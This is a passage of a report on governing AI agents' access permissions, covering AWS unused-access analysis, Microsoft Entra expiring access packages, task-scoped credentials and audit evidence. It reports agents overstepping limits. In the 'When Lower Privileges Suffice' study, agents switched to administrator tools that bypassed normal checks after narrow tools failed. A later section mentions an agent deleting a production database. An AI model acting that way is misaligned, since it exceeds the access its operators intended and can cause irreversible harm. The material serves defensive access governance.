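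AWS argues that access reviews need both software and people. Software can scan every role in every account each day, but it can't determine whether a team is keeping an unused permission for upcoming work, whether someone expected a policy change, or whether the agent's access still suits its role in the business. AWS warns that automation alone "produces findings no one acts on", and that purely manual reviews are too infrequent to catch problems in time. It gives no data for either claim, but the first is consistent with the case of Microsoft's storage token, where a scanner found the token and the company wrongly dismissed the finding.

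AWS doesn't specify how often to do the formal review. It says agents with broad permissions, write access to production data or tools that change things need "frequent review", while low-risk agents that only provide information need it less often. It considers it a mistake to review only once a year or to put every agent on the same schedule. The access-review page calls for weekly work on the analyzer's findings, but a neighbouring page of the lens recommends using the analyzer to look for unused access every quarter. AWS doesn't explain how to combine the two schedules, but a team could clear individual findings each week and look at the overall trend each quarter.

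### Comparing permissions with activity

Suppose the agent that saves a weekly sales summary runs on AWS under its own role. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains that the analyzer first reads the policies attached to the role to determine which services and operations they allow. The analyzer then checks when the role last used each one and reports a finding for any permission the role has not used within a set window.

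AWS sets the default window at 90 days. Customers can choose any length from 1 to 365 days, and the tool evaluates only permissions that have existed for the whole window, according to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*. An unneeded permission granted today therefore cannot produce a finding for 90 days under the default, or for a year under the longest setting.

AWS also runs this analysis in Security Hub, its central console for security findings, at no extra charge. The window there is fixed at 90 days, and the software rechecks its findings every 24 hours, according to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*. The software can also propose a replacement policy that keeps only the permissions the role has used.

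The analyzer can tell for every service whether the role has used it at all. For individual operations, it covers only a published list of "management" operations, which create, delete or change resources such as a storage bucket (a container for files). Operations on the data itself, such as reading or deleting a file, are not on the list. For the sales agent, the results might look like this:

| Permission | The agent's use of it | Result after 90 days |
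|---|---|---|
| Write files to the reports bucket | Every week | No finding |
| Delete files in the reports bucket | Never | No finding, because the analysis leaves out operations on files |
| Create new buckets | Never | Finding: unused operation |
| Any operation in the e-mail service | Never | Finding: unused service |
| Pass a role to another service | Never | No finding, because AWS does not track this operation |

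The two permissions that the analyzer misses are probably the most dangerous in the table. With the first, the agent could delete last year's financial records. With the second, `iam:PassRole`, it could hand a role to another AWS service, which then acts with that role's permissions. Microsoft's old test application was so useful to attackers because it, too, could pass access on. If the team removed everything the analyzer reported, the findings would disappear, but the agent would still have both of these permissions.

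### What each log contains

The analyzer's findings correspond to what AWS calls "last accessed information", a record of when each role last tried to use a service or operation. Reviewers can consult it directly, along with more detailed logs:

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Last accessed information | The last attempt to use each service and each listed management operation | Whether the attempt succeeded, and operations on data |
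| CloudTrail, default settings | Management operations, with their success or refusal | Operations on data |
| CloudTrail with "data events" turned on | Also reading, writing and deleting files, and running functions | Anything from before someone turned it on |
| AgentCore Observability | The agent's tool calls and reasoning | Automatic records for agents outside AWS's own agent runtime |

Last accessed information counts attempts that AWS refused, so a permission can have a recent date even though another rule blocked every request. AWS advises customers to check CloudTrail, its main activity log, to find out whether a request succeeded. The report covers only access from policies attached to the role itself, so it omits any access the sales agent gets through a bucket's own policy.

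AWS does not log data events by default and charges extra to log them. These events include requests that pass through AgentCore Gateway, which connects agents to tools. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway* warns that a busy gateway can generate thousands of log entries in a short time. Customers therefore have a reason to leave this logging off, but a team that wants 90 days of evidence about file deletions for a review on 1 June has to turn on data events by 3 March.

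The lens recommends CloudTrail Lake for long-term storage of the logs. But AWS closed the service to new customers on 31 May 2026 and directs them to CloudWatch, according to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*.

Shared roles can also hide unused permissions. If five agents use one role and only one of them sends e-mail, the e-mail service looks used for all five. A reviewer cannot remove it from the other four without first giving them their own roles. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends identities that make clear in the logs whether an agent or a person acted, but this doesn't help if several agents share an identity. In December 2026, AWS released a preview feature that gives each agent or other running program its own identity. Companies had often shared roles because it was hard to separate identities so finely, according to the Chinese-language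 news report *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026). The feature will make unused permissions easier to find if the analysis can also report each identity's activity separately.

### Does "unused" mean "unneeded"?

An agent may need a permission only rarely. Suppose it needs one at random, independent times, on average once every 180 days. The probability that it doesn't use the permission during a window of *w* days is then e^(−*w*/180). For a 90-day window, this is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. So the analyzer would more likely than not report the permission as unused even though the agent needs it.

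A longer window reduces the error. For 365 days, the probability of no use is e^(−365/180), or about 13%. Reducing it to 5% would require a 539-day window, well beyond the analyzer's maximum. The table gives the probability for other combinations.

| Average time between uses | 90-day window | 180-day window | 365-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 90 days | 37% | 14% | 2% |
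| 180 days | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 365 days | 78% | 61% | 37% |

These figures are for a single check, but Security Hub repeats the check every day, so a mistaken finding becomes much more likely over time. The agent uses the permission only about twice a year on average, and it would need at least four well-spaced uses to avoid any 90-day gap in a year. The chance of at least one such gap is over 99%, so a team that removed every reported permission without asking anyone would almost certainly remove this one within a year.

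Most findings can still be correct. Suppose an agent has 100 permissions, of which 80 are stale and 20 are used twice a year. A single check with a 90-day window would report about 92 of them as unused, and about 12 of those findings would be mistakes. A 365-day window would produce about 83 findings, with about three mistakes. The error rate among findings is fairly low because so many of the permissions are stale. *Permissions on the Loose*, the study of serverless applications, suggests that such a high share is realistic. But the 90-day check would still report more than half of the permissions that the agent needs only occasionally.

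Yearly jobs are easier to handle because they are predictable. A permission that the agent uses only when the company closes its annual accounts will look unused in a 90-day window for about nine months of the year. A 365-day window usually avoids this, unless the job runs late. If the accounts close on 10 January one year and 20 January the next, the permission will look unused for about ten days. Last accessed information goes back at least 400 days for whole services, which would cover the delay. But recording the month of the job in the inventory is simpler, because the reviewer then knows when to expect activity.

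An emergency role, such as one for restoring a database after a disaster, should go unused for years. AWS lets customers exclude such roles from the analysis by tagging them. The exclusion applies to a whole role or user, so emergency permissions belong in a role separate from the agent's everyday one. Someone also has to review the excluded roles by hand, since anyone who can attach the tag can stop the findings for a role.

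AWS's *Example scenarios for using last accessed information* leaves it to the administrator to balance least privilege against keeping access available. If an unused permission could do little harm, it makes sense to allow a long period of disuse and ask the owner before removing it. If the permission could delete a production database, the team might remove it after 30 days of disuse and accept that it will occasionally have to restore the permission, provided it can do so quickly.

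### Does "used" mean "needed"?

Suppose the company stops reading the weekly sales summary, but nobody tells the agent, so it keeps saving the file every Monday. The agent no longer needs its write permission, but the analyzer will never report the permission as unused because the log shows regular use.

This analysis does not distinguish an attacker's use of a permission from the agent's own. If an attacker uses a permission that the agent has not used for months, Security Hub automatically closes the finding because the permission is no longer unused. The role's record then looks better, even though the security team should be worried. The first use of a high-risk permission after a long gap is therefore worth asking the owner about.

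Agents can also use a powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which Parkinson and colleagues cited, tested this in 544 simulated scenarios across areas such as databases, healthcare and education. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, three with narrow privileges and three with broad ones. Any of the six could complete the task alone. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that the narrow tools were sufficient.

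The agent had up to five turns. The first call to each narrow tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeded. The broad tools always worked the first time. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before it had tried every narrow one.

In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The normal enrolment tool was briefly unavailable and returned an error message with an instruction to retry. Instead, the agent used an administrator tool that bypassed the usual checks to force the enrolment. In a real system, a reviewer who looked only at the log would see that the agent had used the administrator tool for a legitimate task, and would probably let the agent keep access to it.

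The rates varied widely among the 11 models. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, made an over-privileged choice in 64.9% of scenarios, and LLaMA-3.1-8B did so in 55.9%. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 scenarios (9.7%), and Claude 4.6 Sonnet in about 2.6%, based on the study's breakdown by type of risk.

Most of GPT-5.2's over-privileged choices followed an error. It started with a broad tool in only five scenarios, but switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. If the narrow tools had worked the first time, its rate of over-privileged choices might have been about 1%. The study mainly measures how agents react when something goes wrong, so the rates would probably be lower in a system where tools rarely fail. But real tools do fail, and one morning of failures could make a broad permission look "used" for the next 90 days.

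Yang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Training models to refuse harmful requests did little for their choice of tools. The rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% for one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for another.
- Instructions to prefer narrow tools, and to retry before using broader ones, reduced the rate. The effect weakened once the narrow tools had started to fail.
- Training specifically on choosing the narrowest sufficient tool worked best. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests.

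The last result may make the models look somewhat better than they are. Narrow tools failed on the first call and succeeded on the second in both training and testing, so the models may partly have learned how the simulation worked. Even so, Qwen3-8B made an over-privileged choice in more than a quarter of the scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues propose showing agents a cost for each additional permission so that they can compare a narrow tool with a broad one before choosing. They have not yet tested whether agents would respond to these costs.

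The deploying organisation's most reliable remedy is to remove the broad tool if a narrow one is enough. A reviewer can find tools to remove by looking at what happened just before each use of a powerful permission. If the agent nearly always used the administrator tool only after the enrolment tool had failed, the team should repair the enrolment tool and remove the administrator tool. This review requires a log of tool calls, because a date of last use doesn't show the failed attempt before it.

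### Do scheduled reviews come too late?

Some security companies argue that scheduled reviews are the wrong method for machine identities. *Non-Human Identity Governance* (Balboni, 2026), an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, argues that service accounts and agents lack the personnel records that help a reviewer judge an employee's access. They often have no clear owner, can vastly outnumber employees, and change whenever someone deploys new software. A monthly or quarterly review may satisfy an auditor, but access changes many times between reviews. Reviewers who don't know what an identity does have to guess, and end up approving everything.

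Balboni would replace periodic approval with continuous validation, in which software applies policies based on actual use, flags unused access, and helps retire identities when the programs that depend on them are gone. She is a product marketing manager at Oasis Security, which sells software for managing machine identities and would benefit if companies accepted her argument. AWS has a similar interest, since it charges for its customisable analyzer by the number of roles and users.

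The argument for continuous analysis is strong for changes in access. If someone gives an agent excessive permissions the day after a quarterly review, the next review is three months away, while an automated alert takes minutes. The argument is much weaker for stale permissions. With a 90-day window, the analyzer cannot report a permission as unused until 90 days after its last use, and handling findings weekly can add another seven days. If the need for a permission ends at a random time, the next quarterly review comes about 45 days later on average. A scheduled review can therefore be faster than continuous analysis if the reviewer knows the need has ended. Shortening the window to 30 days would make continuous analysis faster, but it would also produce many more mistaken findings.

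The larger difficulty is that activity logs don't record the purpose of an activity. Balboni's questions about a machine identity include who owns it and what its business justification is. A log can help answer her other questions, such as whether the identity is still in use and what data it touches. But reviewers can't learn from a log that nobody reads the sales summary any more, or that an unused permission is for a feature due next month. AWS says one common failing in how organisations manage agents' permissions is that reviewers can't tell whether an unused permission is unneeded or being held for planned changes.

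Someone has to supply that information, but they don't have to wait for a scheduled date to do so. The owner can record when a planned feature is due, and the team can remove the permission if the feature isn't released by then. When a project ends, its manager can have the agent's access removed that week, rather than after 90 days without logged activity.

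## Access that expires: Microsoft Entra's renewals and per-task credentials

An owner who records when a planned feature is due still has to come back and remove the permission if the feature never arrives. A permission with an end date stops working on that date unless someone renews it, so the agent loses access if everyone forgets about the permission. Microsoft's Entra ID can apply end dates to agents' access. Some newer designs issue credentials that last for a single task.

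### One agent's access, from creation to expiry

Suppose the agent that saves a weekly sales summary gets its access through Entra:

1. **Identity.** A developer creates the agent's identity from a blueprint.
2. **Owner.** The developer can name a technical owner, who manages the agent's credentials and settings. The owner can be a person or another program.
3. **Sponsor.** Entra requires at least one sponsor, which can be a person or a group. Here it is the head of sales operations. She can disable or delete the agent, but she can't change its settings.
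4. **Access package.** An administrator bundles the access the agent needs into an "access package". The package's policy determines who may request it, who approves requests, when access ends and whether anyone may extend it.
5. **Request.** The sponsor requests the package and gives a business reason. The agent can also request it through a program, or an administrator can assign it.
6. **Notice.** As the end date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor.
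7. **Extension or lapse.** She can request an extension, which can trigger a new approval. If she does nothing, the agent loses the access on the end date.

Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* lists three kinds of access that a package can give an agent: security group membership, API permissions and Entra's own administrative roles. Write access to a storage account isn't among them, so the administrator would give the storage role to a security group and put the group in the package. If someone later gives the group a second role, the agent gets that role too, but the package looks the same.

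The next table shows what each feature records and its release status in early December 2026.

| Feature | What it records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Blueprint, sponsors, any owners | Generally available |
| Access package | Contents, approvers, end date, extension rules | Part of the general release, but API permissions for agents are a preview |
| Sponsor workflows | Notices to managers and cosponsors, changes of sponsor | Part of the general release |
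| Lifecycle policies | Reconfirmations, inactivity, minimum number of sponsors | Preview |
| Dynamic Permissions | Identities with excessive access, the resource, whether Entra has corrected it | Preview |

When Microsoft announced the general release of its agent identities, it did not mark access packages as a preview. Its overview of access packages, however, still labels API permissions for agents as a preview. A company that plans to rely on expiry for API permissions should check their current status first.

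None of these records lists the actions the agent can take. The administrator can add them to the package's description, where the sponsor and the approver may see them.

### What Dynamic Permissions adds

With an access package, the sales agent has write access all week and uses it for perhaps a minute. On 19 October, Microsoft announced a more precise method, Dynamic Permissions, in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). An agent starts with little or no access, receives what an approved task requires, and loses it when the task ends. Company-wide limits keep the agent from ever having more authority than the person it works for, according to *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026).

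The preview that appeared in Entra's console in November seems to do less. Bradley tried it on 17 November and describes it in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (2026). He found a switch for detecting and correcting excessive permissions, a list of detections, and a page for setting which roles one identity must not hold together. For example, a company could forbid any agent to both create invoices and approve payments. He did not see the whole process of granting access for a task and withdrawing it.

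Many types of resource didn't work with the preview. A group in Bradley's test showed "Not applicable", and some applications showed "Unable to check". An administrator who sees an empty list of detections should therefore find out which resources Entra checked before concluding that nobody has excessive access.

Cost may also limit use. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) reported in October that the new controls required either Microsoft 365 E7, at $99 per user per month, or two other products together.

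Microsoft (2026) also extended Privileged Identity Management to agents as a preview in November. This older product makes an identity "eligible" for a powerful role, which the identity then activates for a limited time. The role is inactive for most of the day, but the eligibility is a form of standing access that an inventory listing only active roles would miss.

### Expiry depends on who renews

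An end date removes a stale permission only if nobody renews it by mistake. Suppose the need for a permission ends at a random time, the package lasts *D* days, and the sponsor renews an unneeded permission with probability *p* each time. On average, the stale permission then lasts *D*/2 + *D* × *p*/(1 − *p*) days.

| Package length | No wrong renewals | Half are wrong | Nine in ten are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
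| 30 days | 15 days | 45 days | 285 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 135 days | 855 days |
| 180 days | 90 days | 270 days | 1,710 days |

A careful sponsor with a 180-day access package removes stale access sooner than a careless one with a 30-day package. Shorter packages also mean more notices, which could lead a careful sponsor to review them less carefully.

Sponsors are better placed to judge whether an agent is still useful than how much access it needs. The head of sales operations knows whether anyone still reads the weekly summary, but she may not know whether the agent needs to write to every file in the storage account or only to one folder. If Entra prompts her to extend "Sales reporting", she will approve it because the report is still useful, and the excess access will continue until the new end date.

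The technical owner could check the scope of an agent's permissions, but Entra doesn't require an agent to have one. Microsoft's July 2026 article on agent security recommends a named owner and an explicit purpose for every agent, so a company that follows it has to make the owner compulsory itself. The person who approves an extension should be able to understand the permissions, and would ideally be the owner or a colleague, because two businesspeople who approve each other's requests would check only whether the access is needed, not how broad it is.

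Sponsors don't always come from the business side, either. If a developer creates an agent without naming a sponsor, Entra usually assigns the developer to the role, according to Microsoft's documentation on administrative roles. This is reasonable for a prototype, but at release somebody has to replace the developer with a person who will know when the work ends.

A sponsor who is unsure could disable the agent for a day and see whether anyone complains. She should first find out whether she can re-enable it, because Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent. One passage reserves that right for owners, and another includes it among sponsors' rights.

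### Permissions without an end date

Access packages control only the permissions granted through them. An administrator can still assign a permission directly to an agent, and Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that such assignments lack expiry, approval and audit controls.

Sometimes the administrator has no choice, because packages can't give agents roles defined by individual applications, roles in SAP's business software, or site roles in SharePoint Online, according to Microsoft's setup instructions. Time limits may become available for some of these roles. On 3 December, Microsoft (2026) listed temporary access to application roles through Privileged Identity Management as a public preview.

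The package also doesn't cover permissions that an agent inherits from its blueprint or any API keys it can find, so letting the package expire may not remove the agent's access. If the sales agent has the same API permission through both a package and its blueprint, it will still have that permission after the package expires, even though Entra's record will correctly show that the package ended.

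The administrator can find permissions without an end date by listing everything in the agent's token and subtracting what its packages provide. If the token contains five API permissions and the packages provide three, the other two need an owner, a reason and a date in the inventory. Since Entra won't send a notice for them, the date also has to go in someone's calendar or ticketing system.

Lifecycle policies could help with agents that have many such permissions. EntraDiff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes these policies in *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*. They require periodic reconfirmation and act on inactive agents after a grace period. Because they cover the whole agent, they apply regardless of how it got its permissions. But the sales agent would pass easily and keep its two unnecessary permissions, because it runs every week and somebody wants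 the report.

### When the sponsor leaves

Organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's registry, between its launch in May 2026 and mid-November. Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that this raises the question of who owns each one. Even when an agent's owner is correctly identified, that information becomes outdated when the owner changes jobs.

Microsoft's documentation on managing agents says Entra will automatically transfer a departing sponsor's agents to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* adds that no one is notified of the transfer unless a workflow is set up to do so. A manager could therefore become accountable for a dozen agents without knowing they exist.

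Simform, a consultancy, reads the technical instructions differently. It argues that the transfer happens only if an administrator has added a transfer task to a workflow for people who change roles or leave, and only if the directory lists a manager for that person. Microsoft's instructions support this reading because they list "Transfer agent identity sponsorships to manager" as a task for administrators to select, and Microsoft would have little reason to offer it if Entra always made the transfer anyway.

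A company can test this by creating a harmless agent, making a test user its sponsor, giving that user a manager, and putting the user through the normal leaving process. If the agent doesn't move to the manager, or moves without a message, the administrator should add the workflow tasks. Repeating the test with a user who has no manager in the directory would show what happens to agents in that case.

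Even with a notice, the transfer doesn't teach the new sponsor what each agent does. She may extend every access package because she can't tell which ones matter, or let one lapse and stop a process that customers depend on. Handing over before the old sponsor leaves is better because he can still explain the agents to her. *Control 2.26*, a guide to governing agents in Entra, treats a sponsor's departure as a possible trigger for review tasks and suspension. Suspension suits an agent that can send payments, but a review within 30 days is enough for one that only reads public documents.

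If the sponsor is a group, one person's departure matters less. But every member has a sponsor's rights, and each may assume someone else will answer the notice. The inventory should therefore name one member expected to respond.

### Choosing permissions from the text of a task

Renewals work in weeks or months because people have to make the decisions. To issue different access for every task, the organisation needs a program that decides what each task requires. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, built and tested one. It reads the description of a task before the agent starts and applies three layers:

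- **Role ceiling:** a fixed list of the permissions that agents in each department may ever receive.
- **Task classifier:** a small language model that predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs.
- **Prohibitions:** rules that remove one permission from a dangerous pair. For example, an agent that can read the database loses the ability to send web requests, unless company policy allows its department to combine them.

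The agent receives a permission only if all three layers allow it. In the recommended setup, the classifier's confidence must be at least 80% before it grants a permission in the riskiest group, 60% in the middle group and 40% in the least risky.

The experiment used 600 invented tasks at a fictional company with six departments. A language model labelled each task with the minimum permissions it needed, and an independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with the model's. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

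Noyan measured the excess by giving each permission one, two or three points according to its risk. The 15 permissions totaled 31 points, so removing access worth 15.5 points would count as a 50% reduction.

| Method | Weighted access removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grant everything | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier only | 84.2% | 21% |
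| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three layers | 84.4% | 23% |

Few careful companies would give every agent all 15 permissions, so the role ceiling is the more realistic baseline. Agents limited only by that ceiling had an average of 22.35 points of access per task. Adding the classifier cut this by 78%, to 4.85.

The measure also counts removing a necessary permission as much as removing a useless one, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. But the classifier's unneeded grants came to only 0.53 points per task, so most of the remaining 4.85 points was access that the tasks required. The method removes excess access well, but its main weakness is that it refuses too much.

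Noyan decided before running the experiments that a setting would be practical only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a needed permission and precision was at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. No setting met both conditions. With only 100 test tasks, a result of 23% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 16% to 32%, which is still above the 10% limit, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the failure.

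A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed. But it granted unnecessary permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small classifier at the same confidence thresholds. When Noyan replaced the classifier's decision about external e-mail with a fixed list of approved cases, the share of tasks with a missing permission fell from 21% to 18%.

The results could be worse in a real company. The tasks were synthetic, and the classifier had trained on the same six departments that appeared in the test. No agent carried out any of the tasks, and none of the descriptions came from an attacker. That last gap is serious because someone who can influence a task's description can make the classifier grant more access. Noyan lists tests with hostile descriptions as future work.

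### Rules against dangerous pairs

The prohibitions had no effect in the main test because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then removed the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it, and applied the prohibitions directly to the departments' ceilings. There, the prohibitions reduced weighted access by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments and did not change it in the other three.

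In the departments where they helped, they also blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the pair. The agent held both only because its department sometimes needed each one.

Microsoft's rules about incompatible roles could cause the same problem if a company applies them to agents with broad jobs. Bradley suggests using two agents, one to create invoices and one to approve payments, which avoids the conflict as long as the first can't instruct the second. Noyan suggests letting one agent hold both permissions and blocking it only when it tries to use the second after the first. This would avoid nearly all the false alarms, but nobody has tested it in this system.

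### What to review when access lasts minutes

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but not how much damage it can do in that time. PocketOS's agent deleted the production database in nine seconds, so a ten-minute token with the same authority would have allowed the same deletion.

As with agents that exist for minutes, the reviewer examines the rules for issuing access, which here include the classifier's confidence thresholds. In Noyan's test, lowering them from 80%, 60% and 40% to 50%, 30% and 10% let five more tasks in every 100 run with every permission they needed, but it also raised unneeded access from 0.53 to 0.97 points per task. A developer might make this change to stop complaints, but it nearly doubles excess access for every agent at once, so it should need the same approval as a new permission.

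A new version of the classifier can also change what access agents receive. Noyan points out that a provider can update an external model without the customer knowing and shift the balance between excessive grants and refusals. A classifier the company runs itself stays the same until someone retrains it, so it can fall behind the company's policies.

The service that issues the credentials has standing access to everything it can grant, so its inventory entry should list the strongest of those permissions. The company can limit the damage from a break-in by using a separate service, with a human approver, to grant the few permissions that allow deleting production data or moving money.

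The inventory also needs to record who writes the task descriptions. If one agent writes the task for another, it in effect chooses the second agent's permissions. The reviewer should check that the role ceiling still applies and that the first agent can't get around its own limits this way.

Refused requests show where the rules are too narrow. If 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed, a company running 200 tasks a day would have 46 such tasks daily. For each one, the log should record the task, the missing permission, who approved any wider access, and when that access ended. If people approve the same addition for the same kind of task every morning, the team should change the rule. If a task about meeting notes leads to a request for payroll data, someone should check where the task's description came from.

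Excessive grants produce no such requests, so the reviewer still has to sample finished tasks. In Noyan's results, permission to read the database made up a quarter of all unneeded grants. A reviewer who started with tasks granted that permission would find more unneeded grants than one who sampled purely at random.

Surapani and colleagues identify another gap, the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions. An agent might receive permission to read one customer's record, finish the task, and then receive permission to read the next customer's. Each credential would be narrow and brief, but after 10,000 tasks the agent could have copied the whole customer list. A reviewer who samples single tasks would see nothing wrong, so the log also needs daily totals for each agent and each person who assigns it work.

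### Ambiguous tasks, wrong refusals and old keys

In many real requests, it isn't clear which permissions the agent will need. "Sort out the complaint from the Leeds branch" might mean reading two e-mails or issuing a refund and correcting an invoice. No classifier can reliably predict the permissions, because even the person who wrote the request may not know. The agent can start with read access, find out what happened, and then request permission for a specific change. This works well if the agent states the action and the amount in the second request, but if it asks only for "access to finance", the approver has to guess what it will do.

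Wrong refusals are a stronger objection, since 46 interruptions a day would exhaust most approvers, who might start approving everything without reading it. Noyan's design has a mode that only records what it would have blocked, so a company can measure the problem before anyone's work stops. The company could then enforce the decisions only for the riskiest permissions and leave the others to the role ceiling. Agents would keep more unnecessary read access, but people would see far fewer requests.

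Some older systems accept only long-lived keys and cannot issue a key that expires after ten minutes. Many newer MCP servers also rely on static keys. The usual solution is to put a gateway in front of the system to hold the key. The agent gets a short-lived credential for the gateway, which makes the approved calls on the agent's behalf.

A gateway can also enforce limits that the original service lacks. PocketOS could have kept its Railway token in a gateway that allowed only adding and removing domains. For this to work, the agent would have needed to run on a machine where it couldn't read the gateway's files.

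The long-lived key still exists, however, and anyone who breaks into the gateway gets all the access the key grants. The company now has one copy of the key instead of many, which makes it easier to guard and to replace on a schedule, but the company also has to maintain the gateway. For a single agent that reads a harmless database once a week, a read-only key with a named owner and a replacement date may be the better choice.

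## Audits and experiments: how well people review access

End dates and gateways reduce the number of decisions people make about an agent's access, but someone still has to judge which permissions the agent needs. Auditors have checked whether organisations carry out access reviews, and researchers have measured how well reviewers decide. Nearly all of this evidence concerns employees' accounts.

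### Evidence that a review took place

Suppose a company says it reviewed the access of all its AI agents in June. An auditor in September needs evidence that would look different if nobody had done the review or if the reviewers had missed half the agents. A signed form marked "review complete" is not enough, because it would look the same in either case.

Auditors of US federal systems can follow NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, also known as SP 800-53A, which contains procedures for checking the controls in NIST's catalogue. An assessor examines records, interviews the people responsible and tests how a control works in practice. A checklist from AT&T (2018) applies this approach to account reviews. The assessor looks up how often the organisation has to review accounts, talks to the staff who manage them, and collects four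 records:

- active user and system accounts
- employees who recently left
- recently disabled accounts
- user IDs with the date of each one's last login, generated by the system itself

The records are most useful when compared with each other. If a name appears in both the list of former employees and the list of active accounts, someone probably forgot to disable the account. If the last login is later than the employee's last day, someone has used the account since the employee left.

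The auditor needs somewhat different evidence for a review of AI agents, because a reviewer can remove only one of an agent's permissions and leave its account active.

| What the company should produce | How the auditor can check it |
|---|---|
| A list of every agent, credential and permission, with its source and date | Pick items from the live systems and look for them in the list |
| A reviewer who understands the access and has no stake in keeping it | Ask the reviewer what the agent does with two or three of its permissions |
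| A dated decision for each item | Look for hundreds of approvals within a few minutes |
| Proof of each removal | Look up the permission in the live system and have the agent attempt a harmless use of it |

The auditor has to sample from the live systems because a sample from the company's own list would leave out anything missing from that list. For agents, the live systems include those that store tokens, OAuth grants and inherited permissions.

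Finding a suitable reviewer can be difficult. The developer who built an agent usually knows its permissions best, but she also has to repair the agent if removing one breaks it. She could explain what each permission does and let someone else decide which to remove.

### Missed and incomplete reviews

An access review at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, relied on an incomplete list of users. The accounting firm KPMG tested two of the agency's systems for the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC’s Information Security Program* (2025). Managers of one system had reviewed its users with a list from the FDIC's central identity system. KPMG picked 25 users who had roles in the reviewed system and found that two were missing from the list. If the 25 were a random sample, the true share of missing users could be from about 1% to 26%.

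FDIC policy also requires a review of privileged accounts every 90 days, and the agency had not fully met this requirement for either system. In its human resources system, nobody had documented which roles counted as privileged. Managers had reviewed some privileged accounts, but not all of them every 90 days, and the accounts not reviewed on schedule included those of system administrators and security administrators. An organisation with AI agents could easily make the same mistake if it requires more frequent reviews for "high-risk" agents without defining the term.

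The FDIC accepted all of KPMG's recommendations. KPMG rated the agency's security programme "effective" overall but its identity and access management "not effective". A customer who sees only a supplier's overall rating therefore cannot tell whether its access reviews work.

The accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen examined 24 major applications and support systems at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for the VA Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It found "several instances" of insufficient procedures for reviewing ordinary and privileged accounts, but gave no count. It also found excessive permissions, poorly documented approvals, and many accounts that stayed active too long after their users had left. The auditors recommended consistent reviews, as they had in earlier years.

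The department rejected the recommendation. It argued that other controls already reduced the risk and that it was introducing a new system for managing access. The auditors replied that they had also found weaknesses in several of those controls. But they acknowledged that reviews take a lot of work and often require help from business units outside the IT department. They also noted that the VA's decentralised computer systems have no single point of accountability.

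Some excessive access is hard to find in a list of people and their permissions. FedScoop, covering an inspector general's audit, reported that more than 76,000 network users at US Customs and Border Protection could use a highly privileged service account, which would have let them change passwords or other people's permissions. According to ExecutiveGov, the auditors also found more than 100 paths users could take to give themselves administrator permissions. A reviewer who checked only the permissions assigned directly to each employee might have approved all of those permissions. An AI agent running under an ordinary employee's login would presumably have had the same access.

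Organisations also fail to remove access in the simplest cases, such as when staff leave. In an audit of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, 159 of 190 departed staff still had access after their last day, and 25 of them still had it at least 45 days later, according to Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE’s access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023). Organisations probably do no better at removing access from AI agents, since agents have no leaving date.

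These cases do not show how common such failures are, because inspectors general test a selection of systems and publish the weaknesses they find, and private companies rarely publish their audits.

### 71,464 decisions at one company

An auditor can confirm that someone made a decision, but finding out whether it was right is harder. Groll's dissertation (2025) includes a study he first published with three colleagues in 2021. It covers a real quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The company divided 71,464 decisions among 855 reviewers, who kept 93.9% of the permissions, removed 1.2%, and left 4.8% undecided.

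Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, treat the 1.2% as a sign that reviews work badly. The ten specialists they asked estimated, on average, that about 23% of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations are excessive. The comparison is weak because the specialists were estimating for organisations in general, while the company in Groll's study reviewed access every quarter, so earlier reviews may already have removed much of the excess.

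Groll and his colleagues also looked for individual mistakes. They trained a model on each reviewer's decisions to predict that person's decisions about other permissions. For each approval, they then took a vote among the other reviewers' models, giving more weight to those trained on similar cases. Of 34,744 approvals for one large application, the software flagged 33 as doubtful, and experts who checked them agreed that 30 were wrong. The researchers had chosen a strict setting to keep the number of findings small, so the application may have had many more mistakes.

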